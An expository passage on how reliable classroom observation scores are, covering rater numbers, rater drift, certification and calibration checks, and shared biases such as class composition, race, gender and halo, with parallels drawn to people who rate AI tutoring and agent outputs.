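School staff can do at least as well as recruited raters. Ho and Kane (2013), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, asked 129 principals, assistant principals and peer observers in Hillsborough County, Florida, to score videos of 67 teachers using the district's version of the Framework for Teaching. Each observer gave 24 scores, for a total of more than 3,000.

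The MET project's summary, *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013), gives a reliability of 0.51 when a teacher's own administrator scores one lesson. Reliability rises to 0.58 if the same administrator scores a second lesson, and to 0.67 if a different administrator from the school scores it. Scoring the second lesson takes the same time either way, but it raises reliability more than twice as much when a different administrator does it.

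Ho and Kane also found that observers' good or bad impressions of a teacher from the first few videos tended to linger, which suggests why. A second score from the same person is therefore partly a repeat of the first. In generalizability theory, lingering impressions add to the teacher-by-rater share of the variance, which only additional raters can reduce.

Shorter visits can help free up time for those additional raters. Scores from the first 15 minutes of a lesson were about 60% as reliable as scores from the full lesson, and took a third of the time. One full observation by the teacher's own administrator plus three 15-minute observations by three different peers gave a reliability of 0.67, as high as two full lessons with two administrators. The MET project still recommends at least one or two full-length observations, because observers often saw no sign of some aspects of teaching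 in the first 15 minutes.

### Observers without research training

Most published reliability figures come from researchers who select, train and test their raters. Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero (2026), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings*, collected 45 earlier estimates of how reliable a single observation is, though one estimate came from a student survey. The estimates ranged from 0 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.39. About three-quarters were below 0.50, and only three reached 0.70.

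Ganimian and colleagues then analysed scores from Enseñá por Argentina, a non-profit that places graduates as teachers in schools that struggle to hire. The non-profit observed its teachers to decide who needed help. Coaches and fellow trainees had a one-hour training session on the instruments and some practice on a demonstration lesson, then scored the teachers from 1 to 5 in six areas. Each teacher had two observations during practice teaching, and teachers working in schools had two during the year.

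The reliability of the two-observation average ranged from 0 to 0.75, depending on the year, the setting and who did the scoring. For a single observation, it ranged from 0 to 0.61, with a mean of 0.39, the same as the mean of the earlier estimates. That match is encouraging for organisations that can't afford a research-grade rating operation, but they can't plan around the mean because their own reliability could be as low as 0.

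Part of the pattern seems to contradict Ho and Kane. When one peer scored both of a teacher's practice lessons, reliability was 0.75 in both years. When a different peer scored each lesson, it was 0 in one year and 0.51 in the other. The apparent advantage of using a single rater is probably an illusion, because each lesson had only one rater and the analysis couldn't separate the rater's opinion of the teacher from the teacher's real quality. If a peer scores a friend generously on both lessons, the matching scores look like evidence of good teaching.

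Suppose each of the teachers scored for richness had a different rater, who scored two of the teacher's lessons. An analyst who took the consistency between the two scores at face value would count the teacher, rater and teacher-by-rater shares all as real differences between teachers, and would report a reliability of 0.72 when the true figure was 0.54. Ganimian and colleagues think new teachers probably agree with one another less than a single rater agrees with himself or herself, and they warn that the organisation didn't assign raters at random.

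The samples were also small. Each comparison of peers included 20 to 43 teachers, and the reliability of 0 came from a group of 25 in which the estimated variation between teachers was zero. That estimate doesn't show that all 25 taught equally well. Ganimian and colleagues also cite a 2025 reanalysis of a medical study, which found that the number of raters needed was higher and less certain than the original study had implied. Any recommended number of raters, including Hill and colleagues' two, has a wide margin of error.

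### When the lesson is the thing being scored

All the reliabilities so far are for teachers' scores, so a lesson that was unusually good for its teacher counts as a source of error, even if every rater scored it correctly. That makes sense for a tenure decision, but not for a coach who wants to discuss Tuesday's lesson, because how that lesson differed from the others is part of what the coach wants to know.

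When the lesson is the object of measurement, the lesson share moves from the error to the signal. For richness, the signal becomes 42.5 + 10.5, or 53.0, and the reliability of one lesson's score with *n* raters is

(T + L) / (T + L + (TR + E)/n)

This gives 0.57 for one rater, 0.72 for two and 0.84 for four. The same score from one rater is a better measure of the lesson (0.57) than of the teacher (0.45). These figures again assume that the same raters score every lesson. If each lesson gets its own raters, as usually happens when a project divides work among a large pool, differences in rater severity also count as error and the figures drop to 0.53, 0.69 and 0.82.

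Scoring the lesson instead of the teacher raises reliability more for instruments on which a teacher's lessons vary a lot. In the MET project, a CLASS score from one lesson and one rater had a reliability of 0.31 as a measure of the teacher, because 31% of the variance was between teachers. Another 27% was between lessons by the same teacher, so the same score has a reliability of 0.58 as a measure of the lesson. For the MQI, reliability rises from 0.14 to 0.40.

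A company comparing two AI models as tutors should average scores over many conversations, just as a district should visit several lessons. If the company wants to train a model on the scores, it usually needs to know which conversations went well, so variation between conversations is signal.

Picking the best of several answers from one model is harder. Every candidate has the same "teacher", so the stable differences between teachers, which made up most of the signal above, no longer help. In the richness data, a rater comparing lessons by the same teacher would have only the lesson share to detect, against the residual:

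10.5 / (10.5 + 33.0) = 0.24

Four raters would raise this to 0.56, and reaching 0.80 would take 13. The percentages for AI conversations will differ, and a model's answers may vary more than a teacher's lessons do. But a reliability estimated across many models, some good and some bad, will overstate how well the same raters can choose between two answers from one model.

### When one segment is the thing being scored

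The richness figures are also averages over six to eight segments and five items. A single score for a single segment is less reliable, because averaging over a whole lesson partly cancels a rater's errors on individual segments.

The table below roughly compares two sets of MQI scores. The first column adds the teacher and lesson shares that Hill and colleagues found for single items, which gives the reliability of one rater's score for a whole lesson. The second column repeats Hardy's rank correlations between two raters of the NCTE lessons. These correlations are probably for single segments.

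| MQI item | Whole lesson, one rater | Single segment, two raters compared |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple solution methods | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Explanations | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Lack of clarity | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Developing generalisations | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The segment figure is lower for every item, and the items fall in the same order in both columns. The comparison is loose because the teachers, raters and statistics all differ. After their study, Hill and colleagues also changed the training for explanations and rewrote the item on generalisations. Still, the matching order suggests that some items are harder to rate than others, whoever the raters are.

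Hardy also gives a reliability of 0.11 for one segment, which describes how well one rater's score for that segment would distinguish the teacher from others. Anything specific to the lesson or the segment lowers this figure. Even a perfect rater would get a low one, because seven and a half minutes is a tiny sample of a year's teaching. The 0.11 therefore doesn't mean that 89% of a segment's label is noise.

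The two reliabilities can differ widely, as in this invented example. Suppose the real variance is 1 between teachers, 1 between a teacher's lessons and 2 between the segments of a lesson, and the rater's errors have a variance of 5. One segment's score then has a reliability of 1/9, or 0.11, as a measure of the teacher and 4/9, or 0.44, as a measure of the segment itself. Assessing step labels requires the second kind of reliability, and the correlation between two raters of the same segment is much closer to it than to the first.

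### How many raters one segment needs

When the segment is the object, extra lessons can't help and only extra raters can. The calculation then needs just one number, the reliability *r* of a single rater's score. Averaging *n* raters leaves the signal alone and divides the error variance by *n*, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average of *n* raters = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

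Turned round, it gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability *R*:

*n* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

For a target of 0.80, this simplifies to 4(1 − *r*)/*r*. A single-rater reliability of 0.33 requires nine raters (8.1 rounded up), and a reliability of 0.23 requires 14 (13.4 rounded up).

Those two values are close to the average weighted kappa for the German mathematics lessons and to the kappa for questioning. Treating a weighted kappa as a reliability is a reasonable approximation because quadratic weighted kappa behaves much like an intraclass correlation. The table shows the results of applying the formula to all the German figures, rounded up to whole raters.

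| Aspect of the talk | Single-rater figure | Raters for 0.70 | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of discourse | 0.507 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Explanations | 0.241 | 8 | 13 | 29 |
| Questioning | 0.228 | 8 | 14 | 31 |
| Average of the three | 0.326 | 5 | 9 | 19 |

The German study used two raters per segment. By the same formula, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.67 for the nature of discourse but only 0.37 for questioning. Reaching 0.80 on questioning would have taken 14 raters per segment, or 5,138 sets of scores for the 367 segments instead of 734. Reaching 0.90 would have taken another 17 raters per segment.

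Averaging many weak ratings works when many raters are available. Enseñá por Argentina also surveyed pupils about their teachers. In the 2014 school year, one pupil's answers had a reliability of about 0.25 as a measure of the teacher, based on the variance components in Ganimian and colleagues. The average of about 24 pupils reached 0.85. Collecting these extra ratings took little extra effort because the pupils were already in the room, but nobody has 24 trained raters observing every tutoring conversation.

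The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it overstates the value of adding raters who share a bias or discuss a segment before scoring it.

Some segments need more raters than others, however. Hill and colleagues suggest a triage system for teachers, in which a district observes most of them at low cost and saves extra observations for new teachers and those flagged in a routine evaluation. Similarly, a project could start with two raters for each segment or step and add more only where those two disagree or where a lot depends on the label.

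## Do observers' standards change over time?

The same observer often applies the same rubric differently over time, especially in the first days of scoring. Researchers call this rater drift, and regular calibration doesn't reliably prevent it. The reliability calculations above treated each rater's severity as fixed. If severity changes, a score depends on when the rater gave it as well as on who the rater was.

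Drift is most harmful when raters score material in the order it occurred. Suppose a teacher gives four lessons over a year, and each deserves an average CLASS score of 4. If the rater scores them in order and grows more lenient along the way, the lessons might get 3.4, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6.

| Order of scoring | Lesson 1 | Lesson 2 | Lesson 3 | Lesson 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As taught (1, 2, 3, 4) | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
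| Shuffled (3, 1, 4, 2) | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

In the first row the teacher seems to have improved by more than a point, although only the rater changed. In the second row the same drift makes the scores uneven but leaves no upward trend. A second rater might not expose the problem, because if both raters grow lenient at the same pace, they will agree on every lesson and both report an improvement that never happened.

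### Two years of CLASS scores

Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied drift in the scores of 458 middle-school teachers on CLASS-Secondary, the version of CLASS for older pupils. The scores covered two years. The researchers added three trends to a generalizability model. In simplified form:

score = teacher, lesson and rater effects + trend in teaching + trend in average severity + trend in this rater's own severity + error

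The trend in teaching is tracked by lesson date, and the other two trends by how far the raters have got through the scoring. Casabianca and colleagues modelled trends with B-splines, which are smooth curves made by joining short pieces. Unlike a straight line, such a curve can drop steeply in the first week and then level off.

An analyst can separate a change in teaching from a change in raters' standards only if the scoring schedule differs from the teaching schedule. If raters score every lesson on the day it takes place, any shift in standards that they all share looks exactly like a change in teaching. Video helps because a rater can watch a September lesson in May.

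Casabianca and colleagues found that teaching quality changed little over the two years. Rater drift, however, was very large during raters' first days and continued through nearly two years of scoring. The model's estimates also show that differences in severity between raters grew over the course of the study, even though the raters had regular calibration sessions.

The trends contributed less variation than stable differences between raters, raters' errors on particular lessons, or the unexplained residual. Drift is therefore a smaller problem than these other errors for a district that wants to rank teachers, provided that it spreads each teacher's lessons across the scoring period. Drift matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether teaching improved, because the real change may be smaller than the change in the raters. The early drift is especially troublesome if all the raters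 start work together and score lessons as they come in, because their least stable scores will then fall on the earliest lessons, which are the baseline for measuring improvement.

Drift can also be harmless. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that scoring in mathematics stayed fairly stable from one round of tests to the next. In English, raters became slightly more severe on short answers, and on essays they became more severe on some traits and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a pupil's result was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company and has an interest in that conclusion, but the result is plausible because a pupil's total combines many items, so drift in opposite directions partly cancels. This cancellation does not occur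 within a single segment score or step label.

### Differences that remain after training

Raters also differ in severity from the outset. *Examining Rater Effects on the Classroom Assessment Scoring System* (2021) covers 77 teachers and 13 observers and reports significant rater effects in all three CLASS domains. The researchers suspected that these effects might explain why CLASS scores predict children's outcomes so weakly, but adjusting the scores for rater effects didn't improve the predictions. That fits the MET project's finding that differences in general severity added little error.

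Christi Bergin and colleagues had 1,324 evaluators each rate four ten-minute classroom videos at the end of their training, before their standards had much time to drift. Accuracy was high overall but varied considerably between evaluators, according to the summary in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion, 2026). The University of Missouri's *Additional training can help principals have high overall accuracy in teacher observation* (2018) adds that principals found "formative assessment" especially hard to rate accurately. This item asks whether the teacher ensures that all students are learning during the lesson, which takes a lot of inference to judge. Bergin helped to develop the evaluation system that provided the training, so the variation between evaluators is probably a more reliable finding than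 the high average accuracy.

### Certification, calibration and hidden checks

Observation projects use four main checks on their raters. Three of them rely on master scores, which experts have agreed on in advance.

| Check | What the rater does | Can it reveal drift that all raters share? |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Scores several master-scored videos before starting work | No, because it comes too early |
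| Calibration | Scores a master-scored video at intervals, knowing that it is a test | Yes, if the master scores stay fixed |
| Validation | Scores master-scored videos hidden among ordinary ones | Yes, and the rater can't put on a special effort |
| Double scoring | Scores a video that another rater also scores | No, because it only compares raters with one another |

The MET project used all four. *Designing Teacher Evaluation Systems* (2016) describes up to thirty hours of online training, a four-hour certification test and, for about 5% of classrooms, a second rater. Raters also listed things that might bias them, such as school uniforms or the way a teacher arranged the room, and updated the list as they worked. Few school districts could afford all this. Joe, Tocci and colleagues (2013), who were on the team that built this scoring system, concede in *Foundations of Observation* that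 only limited research supports the practices they recommend.

The pass mark for certification is one weak point. *Designing Teacher Evaluation Systems* explains that the project adjusted it to the supply of raters, taking the highest scorers until it had enough. Mark White argued in 2018 that the resulting standard was too lenient. In his simulation of the MET tests, a rater who scored half the items skilfully and guessed at random on the rest had a 96% chance of passing on the Framework for Teaching.

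Guessing works even better for a candidate who knows which scores are common. The CLASS test accepted near misses, and lessons cluster in a narrow part of the scale. In White's simulation, raters who scored only 20% of items skilfully and gave the rest their most common scores passed CLASS certification 94% of the time. This assumes that the test videos resemble ordinary lessons. The strategy is much less effective when the videos cover the whole range of quality, but such a test uses time on teaching that raters will seldom see. The simulation is also simplified, since real raters don't divide items neatly into those they understand and those they guess. Still, White shows that passing doesn't prove a rater can tell ordinary lessons apart.

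A stricter pass mark wouldn't solve the problem if the test measures raters badly. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* examines this possibility with the MET project's calibration and validation data. The researchers measured error as the squared distance between a rater's score and the master score, averaged over the rubric's items. Differences in skill between raters accounted for less than 10% of the variation in error. For most of the rubrics and datasets, more than half of the variation came from the residual, which includes errors that a rater makes on a video on one occasion but not on another. The researchers could see this inconsistency directly because MET raters often scored the same calibration video again, after 17 days on average.

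A short test therefore says little about the person who takes it. Suppose differences between raters make up 10% of the variation in error, the top of the range. A test with *n* videos then measures a rater's accuracy with a reliability of

10 / (10 + 90/*n*)

That is 0.36 for five videos, a typical length for a certification test, and 0.69 for twenty. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* concludes that more than 20 videos are often necessary to show that a rater can distinguish between lessons whose quality differs by an ordinary amount. Typical errors were about as large as the standard deviation of the lesson scores, enough to move an average lesson to the 16th or 84th percentile. Dismissing a few bad raters won't fix this, because nearly everyone makes large errors on some videos.

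These results weaken the case for using calibration as a pass-or-fail test more than the case for using it as training. A calibration meeting can reveal a misunderstanding of the rubric, even though scores on one video can't identify the poor raters. But when a group settles its scores by consensus, without master scores, its members can all shift to a new standard.

Hidden, re-scored videos remain useful for tracking the whole pool of raters. One rater who scores an old video half a point higher than before may just be inconsistent. Averaged over fifty raters, individual inconsistencies largely cancel, so a half-point rise is much harder to dismiss. The check can therefore detect a shared drift long before it can reliably identify which raters have drifted.

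### Drift among people who rate AI outputs

Few researchers have measured drift directly among people who rate AI outputs, and most recent evidence comes from small groups or only two points in time. The closest parallel to classroom observation is Zhang and Esposito's *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which analysed 2,611 recorded job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Reviewers scored the interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026, using a rubric that included latency, interruptions and conversation structure.

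One reviewer worked on every batch. A second joined in May, scored roughly half of each later batch, and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches. The agent was improving at the time, but the stricter reviewer lowered the average by nearly as much, so the raw scores showed almost no trend (0.002 standard deviations a month). After adjusting for who had done the scoring, Zhang and Esposito estimated a rise of 0.53 standard deviations from March to August.

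A single correction for strictness wouldn't have been enough. The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher on latency, which requires a judgment about how long a pause is too long, but he agreed with the first on whether the video froze. He was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of interviews while she flagged them in 5.0%. The gap between the two also varied across the batches they shared, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more than chance would readily explain, but it showed no steady trend.

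Zhang and Esposito could estimate the gap because the reviewers overlapped. They acknowledge, however, that if both reviewers' standards had moved in the same direction, the overlap would not distinguish that shift from a change in the agent. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is some outside evidence that the agent really improved. But the mix of candidates was also changing, and this may have affected both the scores and the complaints.

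Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, checked for drift by showing raters the same item twice. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from 0 to 10. A few weeks later, they rated the same human-written idea again, along with six more AI ideas selected by a system tuned to their first ratings. The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44. Subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea turned the AI system's apparent gain into a loss of 0.16.

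The paper's title claims more than the data support. The 95% confidence interval for the rise of 0.44 runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the raters as a group may not have drifted at all. The interval for the corrected change, from −0.77 to 0.45, also includes the full original gain. The study provides clearer evidence of inconsistency than of drift. The intraclass correlation between a researcher's two ratings of the same idea was 0.59, and a single researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that the researcher had changed their mind.

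Smaller checks with repeated items also show considerable inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected inconsistent cases to study, so this example doesn't show how common such swings are. Such inconsistency may also be random error rather than drift.

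Annotators' standards can shift between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether phrases in research papers were annoying. One annotator marked phrases as annoying at a steady rate after the first fifth of the work. The other marked 5.6% of items from 2026 papers in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which was labelled on a different day. This annotator's rate was steady within each batch. The items were in random order, so the increase affected comparisons between groups of papers less than it affected the overall rate.

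In the other project, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell by more than 0.32 over eight batches, and the labelling patterns of two annotators suggested that they had started labelling mechanically. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that the annotators labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. A kappa of 0.98 is so high that the annotators may have been conferring. If so, the overall kappa of 0.76, which the researchers call excellent, overstates the labels' reliability.

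A campaign to label AI outputs has the same confound as scoring lessons in the order they were taught, but more things change at once. Suppose labellers judge a tutoring model's hints in March and its successor's hints in June, and the share they call good rises from 60% to 70%. The new model may be better, or the labellers may have grown more lenient. The developer may also have rewritten the guidelines in May to accept hints that name the next step, as the hint about sixths nearly does. If the guidelines and the model changed at the same time, the developer can't separate their effects using the labels alone.

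Drift in labellers' standards can hide a model's progress or create the appearance of it. Labellers who spend weeks reading better answers may come to expect them, and mark down a hint they would have praised in March. Zhang and colleagues mention that this kind of adaptation may have affected their raters, though their design couldn't isolate it. A developer can check for drift by mixing some of the March hints into the June batch without identifying them. If the labellers now rate 70% of those old hints as good too, the apparent improvement came from the labellers or the guidelines rather than the model.

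## Which errors do raters share, and does agreement show they are right?

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they share some errors. Observers tend to give teachers higher scores when the pupils were already doing well, and they score women above men by more than the teachers' results seem to justify. Adding raters would mostly repeat these errors. Each documented bias is small, but it is more worrying that judges in some experiments agreed about who taught well and were no more accurate than chance.

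### What extra raters can't fix

Let S, B and E be the variances of the lessons' real quality (the signal), the raters' shared bias and their independent errors, and assume that the three are unrelated. If *k* raters score each lesson, the squared correlation between their average score and the real quality is

S / (S + B + E/*k*)

Researchers can't calculate this from ratings alone. The reliability that they measure is

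(S + B) / (S + B + E/*k*)

B is now in the numerator because shared bias raises reliability, just as signal does. The table shows both results for S = 0.4, B = 0.1 and E = 0.5.

| Raters | Squared correlation with real quality | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Four raters reach the usual reliability target of 0.80, but the squared correlation between their scores and real quality is only 0.64. With unlimited raters, the scores would look perfectly reliable, but the squared correlation would rise only to 0.80.

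B measures errors that raise the ratings of some lessons and lower those of others, such as a shared liking for lively teachers. It doesn't include a constant bias, which leaves the ranking of the lessons unchanged. To detect the errors in B, researchers need evidence from outside the ratings, such as pupils' test results, or a comparison of the same teacher with different classes.

### Pupils who make a teacher look better

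Teachers of strong pupils get higher observation scores. *Classroom Composition Affects Teacher Performance Ratings* (Delgado and Sartain, 2026) reports that in Chicago, 40% of the teachers whose classes were in the bottom quarter for earlier test results were in the bottom quarter for observation scores, and only 11% were in the top quarter. It also cites a 2014 study by Whitehurst, Chingos and Lindquist, in which teachers of high-achieving pupils were nearly four times as likely as teachers of low-achieving pupils to score in the top fifth. Neither result establishes that raters are biased, because schools may give their strongest classes to their best teachers.

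Random assignment rules out that explanation. In the MET project's second year, some schools drew up class lists and researchers randomly assigned them to teachers of the same grade. Steinberg and Garrett examined what observation scores measure in *Classroom Context and Measured Teacher Performance* (2015), and in 2016 they published their full analysis of the MET data, covering 834 teachers whom trained reviewers had scored on the Framework for Teaching (Sawchuk, 2016, *Assessment Report Roundup*). Penn GSE's *Study calls into Question the Effectiveness and Fairness of Many High-Stakes Teacher Evaluations* reports that mathematics teachers were six times more likely to be among the top performers if they had the highest-achieving pupils, and English teachers were twice as likely.

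The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. Gill, Shoji and colleagues (2016) also used MET data in *The content, predictive power, and potential bias in five widely used teacher observation instruments*, but found that the make-up of the class affected scores on only some instruments, and more in English than in mathematics.

Even when classes are randomly assigned, lessons with high-achieving pupils may be better, because a teacher can ask harder questions when the pupils can answer them. eSchool News (2016) reports that Steinberg and Garrett found higher scores for "communicating with students" and "engaging students in learning" among teachers with high-achieving pupils. Scores for questioning techniques and the use of assessment were largely unrelated to pupils' achievement. This pattern is consistent with a real difference in the lessons, since pupils who find the work manageable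 probably do engage more. If the lessons did differ, the observers scored them correctly, and the error is in giving the teacher all the credit.

Campbell and Ronfeldt (2016), in *Observational Evaluation of Teachers*, compared the scores each MET teacher received in different classes in the same year. They controlled for each class's value-added score, which estimates how much the teacher raised test results beyond what the pupils' earlier results would predict. Teachers still received lower ratings in classes with more Black, Hispanic, male or low-performing pupils. Campbell and Ronfeldt thought real differences in teaching were unlikely to explain this. According to Delgado and Sartain, Campbell and Ronfeldt's 2018 article was more cautious and allowed that both rater bias and real differences might contribute.

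Delgado and Sartain's own study provides the best evidence for bias. They followed 10,934 Chicago teachers for up to five years and compared each teacher's observation scores in years with stronger and weaker classes at the same school. Principals and assistant principals gave the scores, which counted towards personnel decisions. They measured class strength by combining pupils' earlier test results, grades, attendance, suspensions and repeated years. When a teacher's class was one standard deviation stronger, the teacher's score rose by 0.07 standard deviations. A simpler comparison between teachers found an association of 0.17, so more than half of that larger association came from differences between teachers and schools.

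Value-added scores fell in the years when teachers had stronger classes, although pupils should have learned more if those classes had brought out better teaching. Delgado and Sartain infer that evaluators were giving teachers credit for having stronger pupils. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. They acknowledge that high-achieving pupils may have less room to improve on the tests. A class discussion can also be better without raising test results. Hunter and Steinberg found another hint of bias, as evaluators gave lower scores in classes with more economically disadvantaged pupils, while teachers rating themselves did not. However, teachers may make allowances for a difficult class when they judge their own work.

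Delgado and Sartain also adjusted the observation scores for class strength, and the correlation between one year's scores and the next fell from 0.75 to 0.69. We would expect this from the formula if teachers get similar classes each year, because the bias then repeats and looks like reliability. But the adjusted scores didn't match value-added any better than the originals (0.21 against 0.23). The adjustment may therefore have removed some real differences between teachers too, a risk Delgado and Sartain point out.

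Labels for an AI tutor could have the same problem. After the hint about sixths, a quick pupil writes 5/6 and a struggling pupil writes 2/6. Raters who see these replies may all call the hint good in the first case and bad in the second, although the tutor wrote the same words. Some of that difference is legitimate, because a good tutor adapts hints to the pupil, but some of it credits the tutor for having an easier pupil.

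### Teachers' race and gender

*Potential Race and Gender Biases in High-Stakes Teacher Observations* (Grissom and Bartanen, 2021) analysed about 460,000 annual scores for Tennessee teachers over eight years. Women outscored men by 0.30 standard deviations (about 0.18 points on the five-point scale), and white teachers outscored Black teachers by 0.15 standard deviations (about 0.09 points).

Grissom and Bartanen define bias as any systematic difference between a teacher's score and the teacher's true effectiveness. Under this definition, bias can come from prejudice, difficult classes or rubrics that undervalue some good practices. To account for real differences in teaching, they compared teachers with similar experience, qualifications and value-added scores for both tests and attendance. Gaps of 0.23 for gender and 0.14 for race remained.

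Among teachers who had both kinds of value-added score, these controls widened the race gap. Black teachers did about as well as white teachers on test results and better on attendance, yet they received lower observation scores. The gap may look slightly smaller after the controls, but the figures with and without them come from different groups of teachers, since only some teachers had both scores.

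An unmeasured difference in teaching between the groups could explain the remaining gaps without bias. Grissom and Bartanen calculated how large that difference would have to be. The race gap would remain even if the difference were large, but the gender gap would remain only if it were small or medium.

Adding raters of different races might partly reduce the race gap, because teachers got somewhat higher scores from raters of their own race. The race gap was 0.37 standard deviations in town and rural schools but only 0.02 in urban ones. The gender gap didn't depend on whether the rater was a man or a woman. If it reflects bias, male and female raters share that bias, so changing the mix of men and women won't reduce it.

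Other studies support the gender gap more clearly than the idea that raters treat Black teachers differently. In the MET data, Campbell and Ronfeldt also found lower ratings for men, but the make-up of Black teachers' classes largely explained their lower scores. *What Explains the Race Gap in Teacher Performance Ratings* (Steinberg and Sartain, 2020) found that differences between schools explained most of the race gap in Chicago. A low score caused by a difficult class is still unfair to a Black teacher, but the remedy would differ from the one for prejudice.

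These effects account for little of the variation in scores. The effect of class strength in Chicago explains about 0.5% (0.07 squared). Men make up 21% of Tennessee's teachers, so a gender gap of 0.23 explains about 0.9%. The race gap explains about 0.2%. Together they explain less than 2%, whereas the invented example assumed a shared bias of 10%.

A small share of the variation can still matter greatly to some teachers. In Tennessee's town and rural schools, Black men scored 0.72 standard deviations below white women before any controls. When Delgado and Sartain adjusted Chicago's scores for class strength, Black teachers rose about eight percentile points in the ranking on average.

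### Halo and leniency

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a lesson or teacher influences the scores for separate items. Many observation instruments make this easy. *Emerging limitations of global teacher observation protocols* describes "global" protocols, in which observers score several aspects of teaching from one overall review of a lesson. An observer who likes the lesson may then score the questioning and the explanations generously without having noticed much about either.

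In the Chicago data, a stronger class raised a teacher's scores for classroom environment by 0.09 standard deviations and for instruction by 0.07. It also raised scores for planning and for professional responsibilities by 0.05 each, although those cover work outside the lesson. Delgado and Sartain suggest that an evaluator's bias may carry over from one area to another. They can't rule out a real improvement, since a teacher with an easier class may have more energy for planning. Grissom and Bartanen likewise found race and gender gaps of similar size in all four parts of the main Tennessee rubric.

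Averaging a rater's scores over many items won't remove a halo, because the same impression raises or lowers all the scores. Averaging over raters will remove it only if their impressions differ. If they are all impressed by the same confident voice, the halo becomes part of B.

Leniency can also hide differences between teachers. *Can We Identify a Successful Teacher Better, Faster, and Cheaper* (Gargani and Strong, 2014) cites a 2009 study by The New Teacher Project that examined more than 36,000 evaluations and found that principals had judged 97% of teachers "superior" or "excellent".

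Principals may be especially lenient towards their own staff. *Classroom Observations*, a post from the American Institutes for Research, describes a suburban district where 28 principals and 10 peer observers watched the same lessons at the same time. The peers came from other schools and didn't know the teachers. Principals gave higher scores on average, and all eight of the most lenient raters were principals. But five of the eight harshest raters were also principals, so much of the problem was inconsistency between principals rather than shared leniency.

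Principals and peers rated the same lessons, so better teaching can't explain the gap between their ratings. Principals may have wanted to keep their teachers happy, or may have drawn on what they already knew about them. Another possible reason is that only the peers had been trained as observers. If principals' extra knowledge made their ratings more accurate, those ratings should predict pupils' later progress better than the peers' do. But a 2014 Brookings Institution report, quoted by AIR, found that ratings by observers from outside the school predicted the next year's value-added scores better than ratings by administrators inside it.

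### When judges agree and are wrong

*Do we know a successful teacher when we see one* (Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioglu, 2011) tested whether the ratings judges agreed on matched teachers' results. In three experiments, judges watched videos of teachers whose value-added scores the researchers already knew. According to Gargani and Strong, the videos were short clips of seven California teachers in the first experiment and eight Tennessee teachers in the other two. Four of the Tennessee teachers had scored at least half a standard deviation above the district average in each of the previous three years, and the other four had scored at least that far below it.

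The judges came from various backgrounds and used either their intuition or an established observation instrument. They agreed strongly about which teachers were effective, but their judgments were no more accurate than chance. Fifteen teachers are too few to establish how badly judges do in general. Still, the gaps between the Tennessee teachers were large, which should have made the task easier. The videos also contained useful evidence, because some of the instrument's items about instruction predicted effectiveness. The judges apparently made poor use of that evidence when forming their overall impressions.

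Gargani and Strong then built a shorter instrument, the Rapid Assessment of Teacher Effectiveness (RATE), and kept the items that tracked value-added. The final version has six items, including questioning, clarity and time on task. In the last two of their seven studies, raters with about four hours of training watched 20 minutes of a lesson from each of 27 teachers. They correctly placed 78% and 70% of the teachers above or below the district average for value-added. Calling every teacher above average would have been right 56% of the time. These results suggest that selecting items carefully can help, although Gargani and Strong tested their own instrument on small samples.

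RATE raters first scored each teacher independently, then compared notes and could revise their scores, so the results also show the effect of discussion.

| | Study 6: before | Study 6: after | Study 7: before | Study 7: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rating | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with value-added that year | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Discussion made the raters look much more reliable but hardly changed how well their scores tracked pupils' progress. In an earlier study, all three pairs of raters reached perfect agreement after discussion, but each pair still misclassified two of the eight teachers.

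Discussion can turn independent error (E) into shared bias (B). If it moves 0.4 from E to B in the invented example, one rater's measured reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.90, while the squared correlation with real quality stays at 0.40. Adding raters who share the new consensus then helps much less, because the limit falls from 0.80 to 0.44. Discussion can also correct mistakes, and 27 teachers are too few to detect a small gain in accuracy, but higher agreement after discussion isn't evidence of such a gain.

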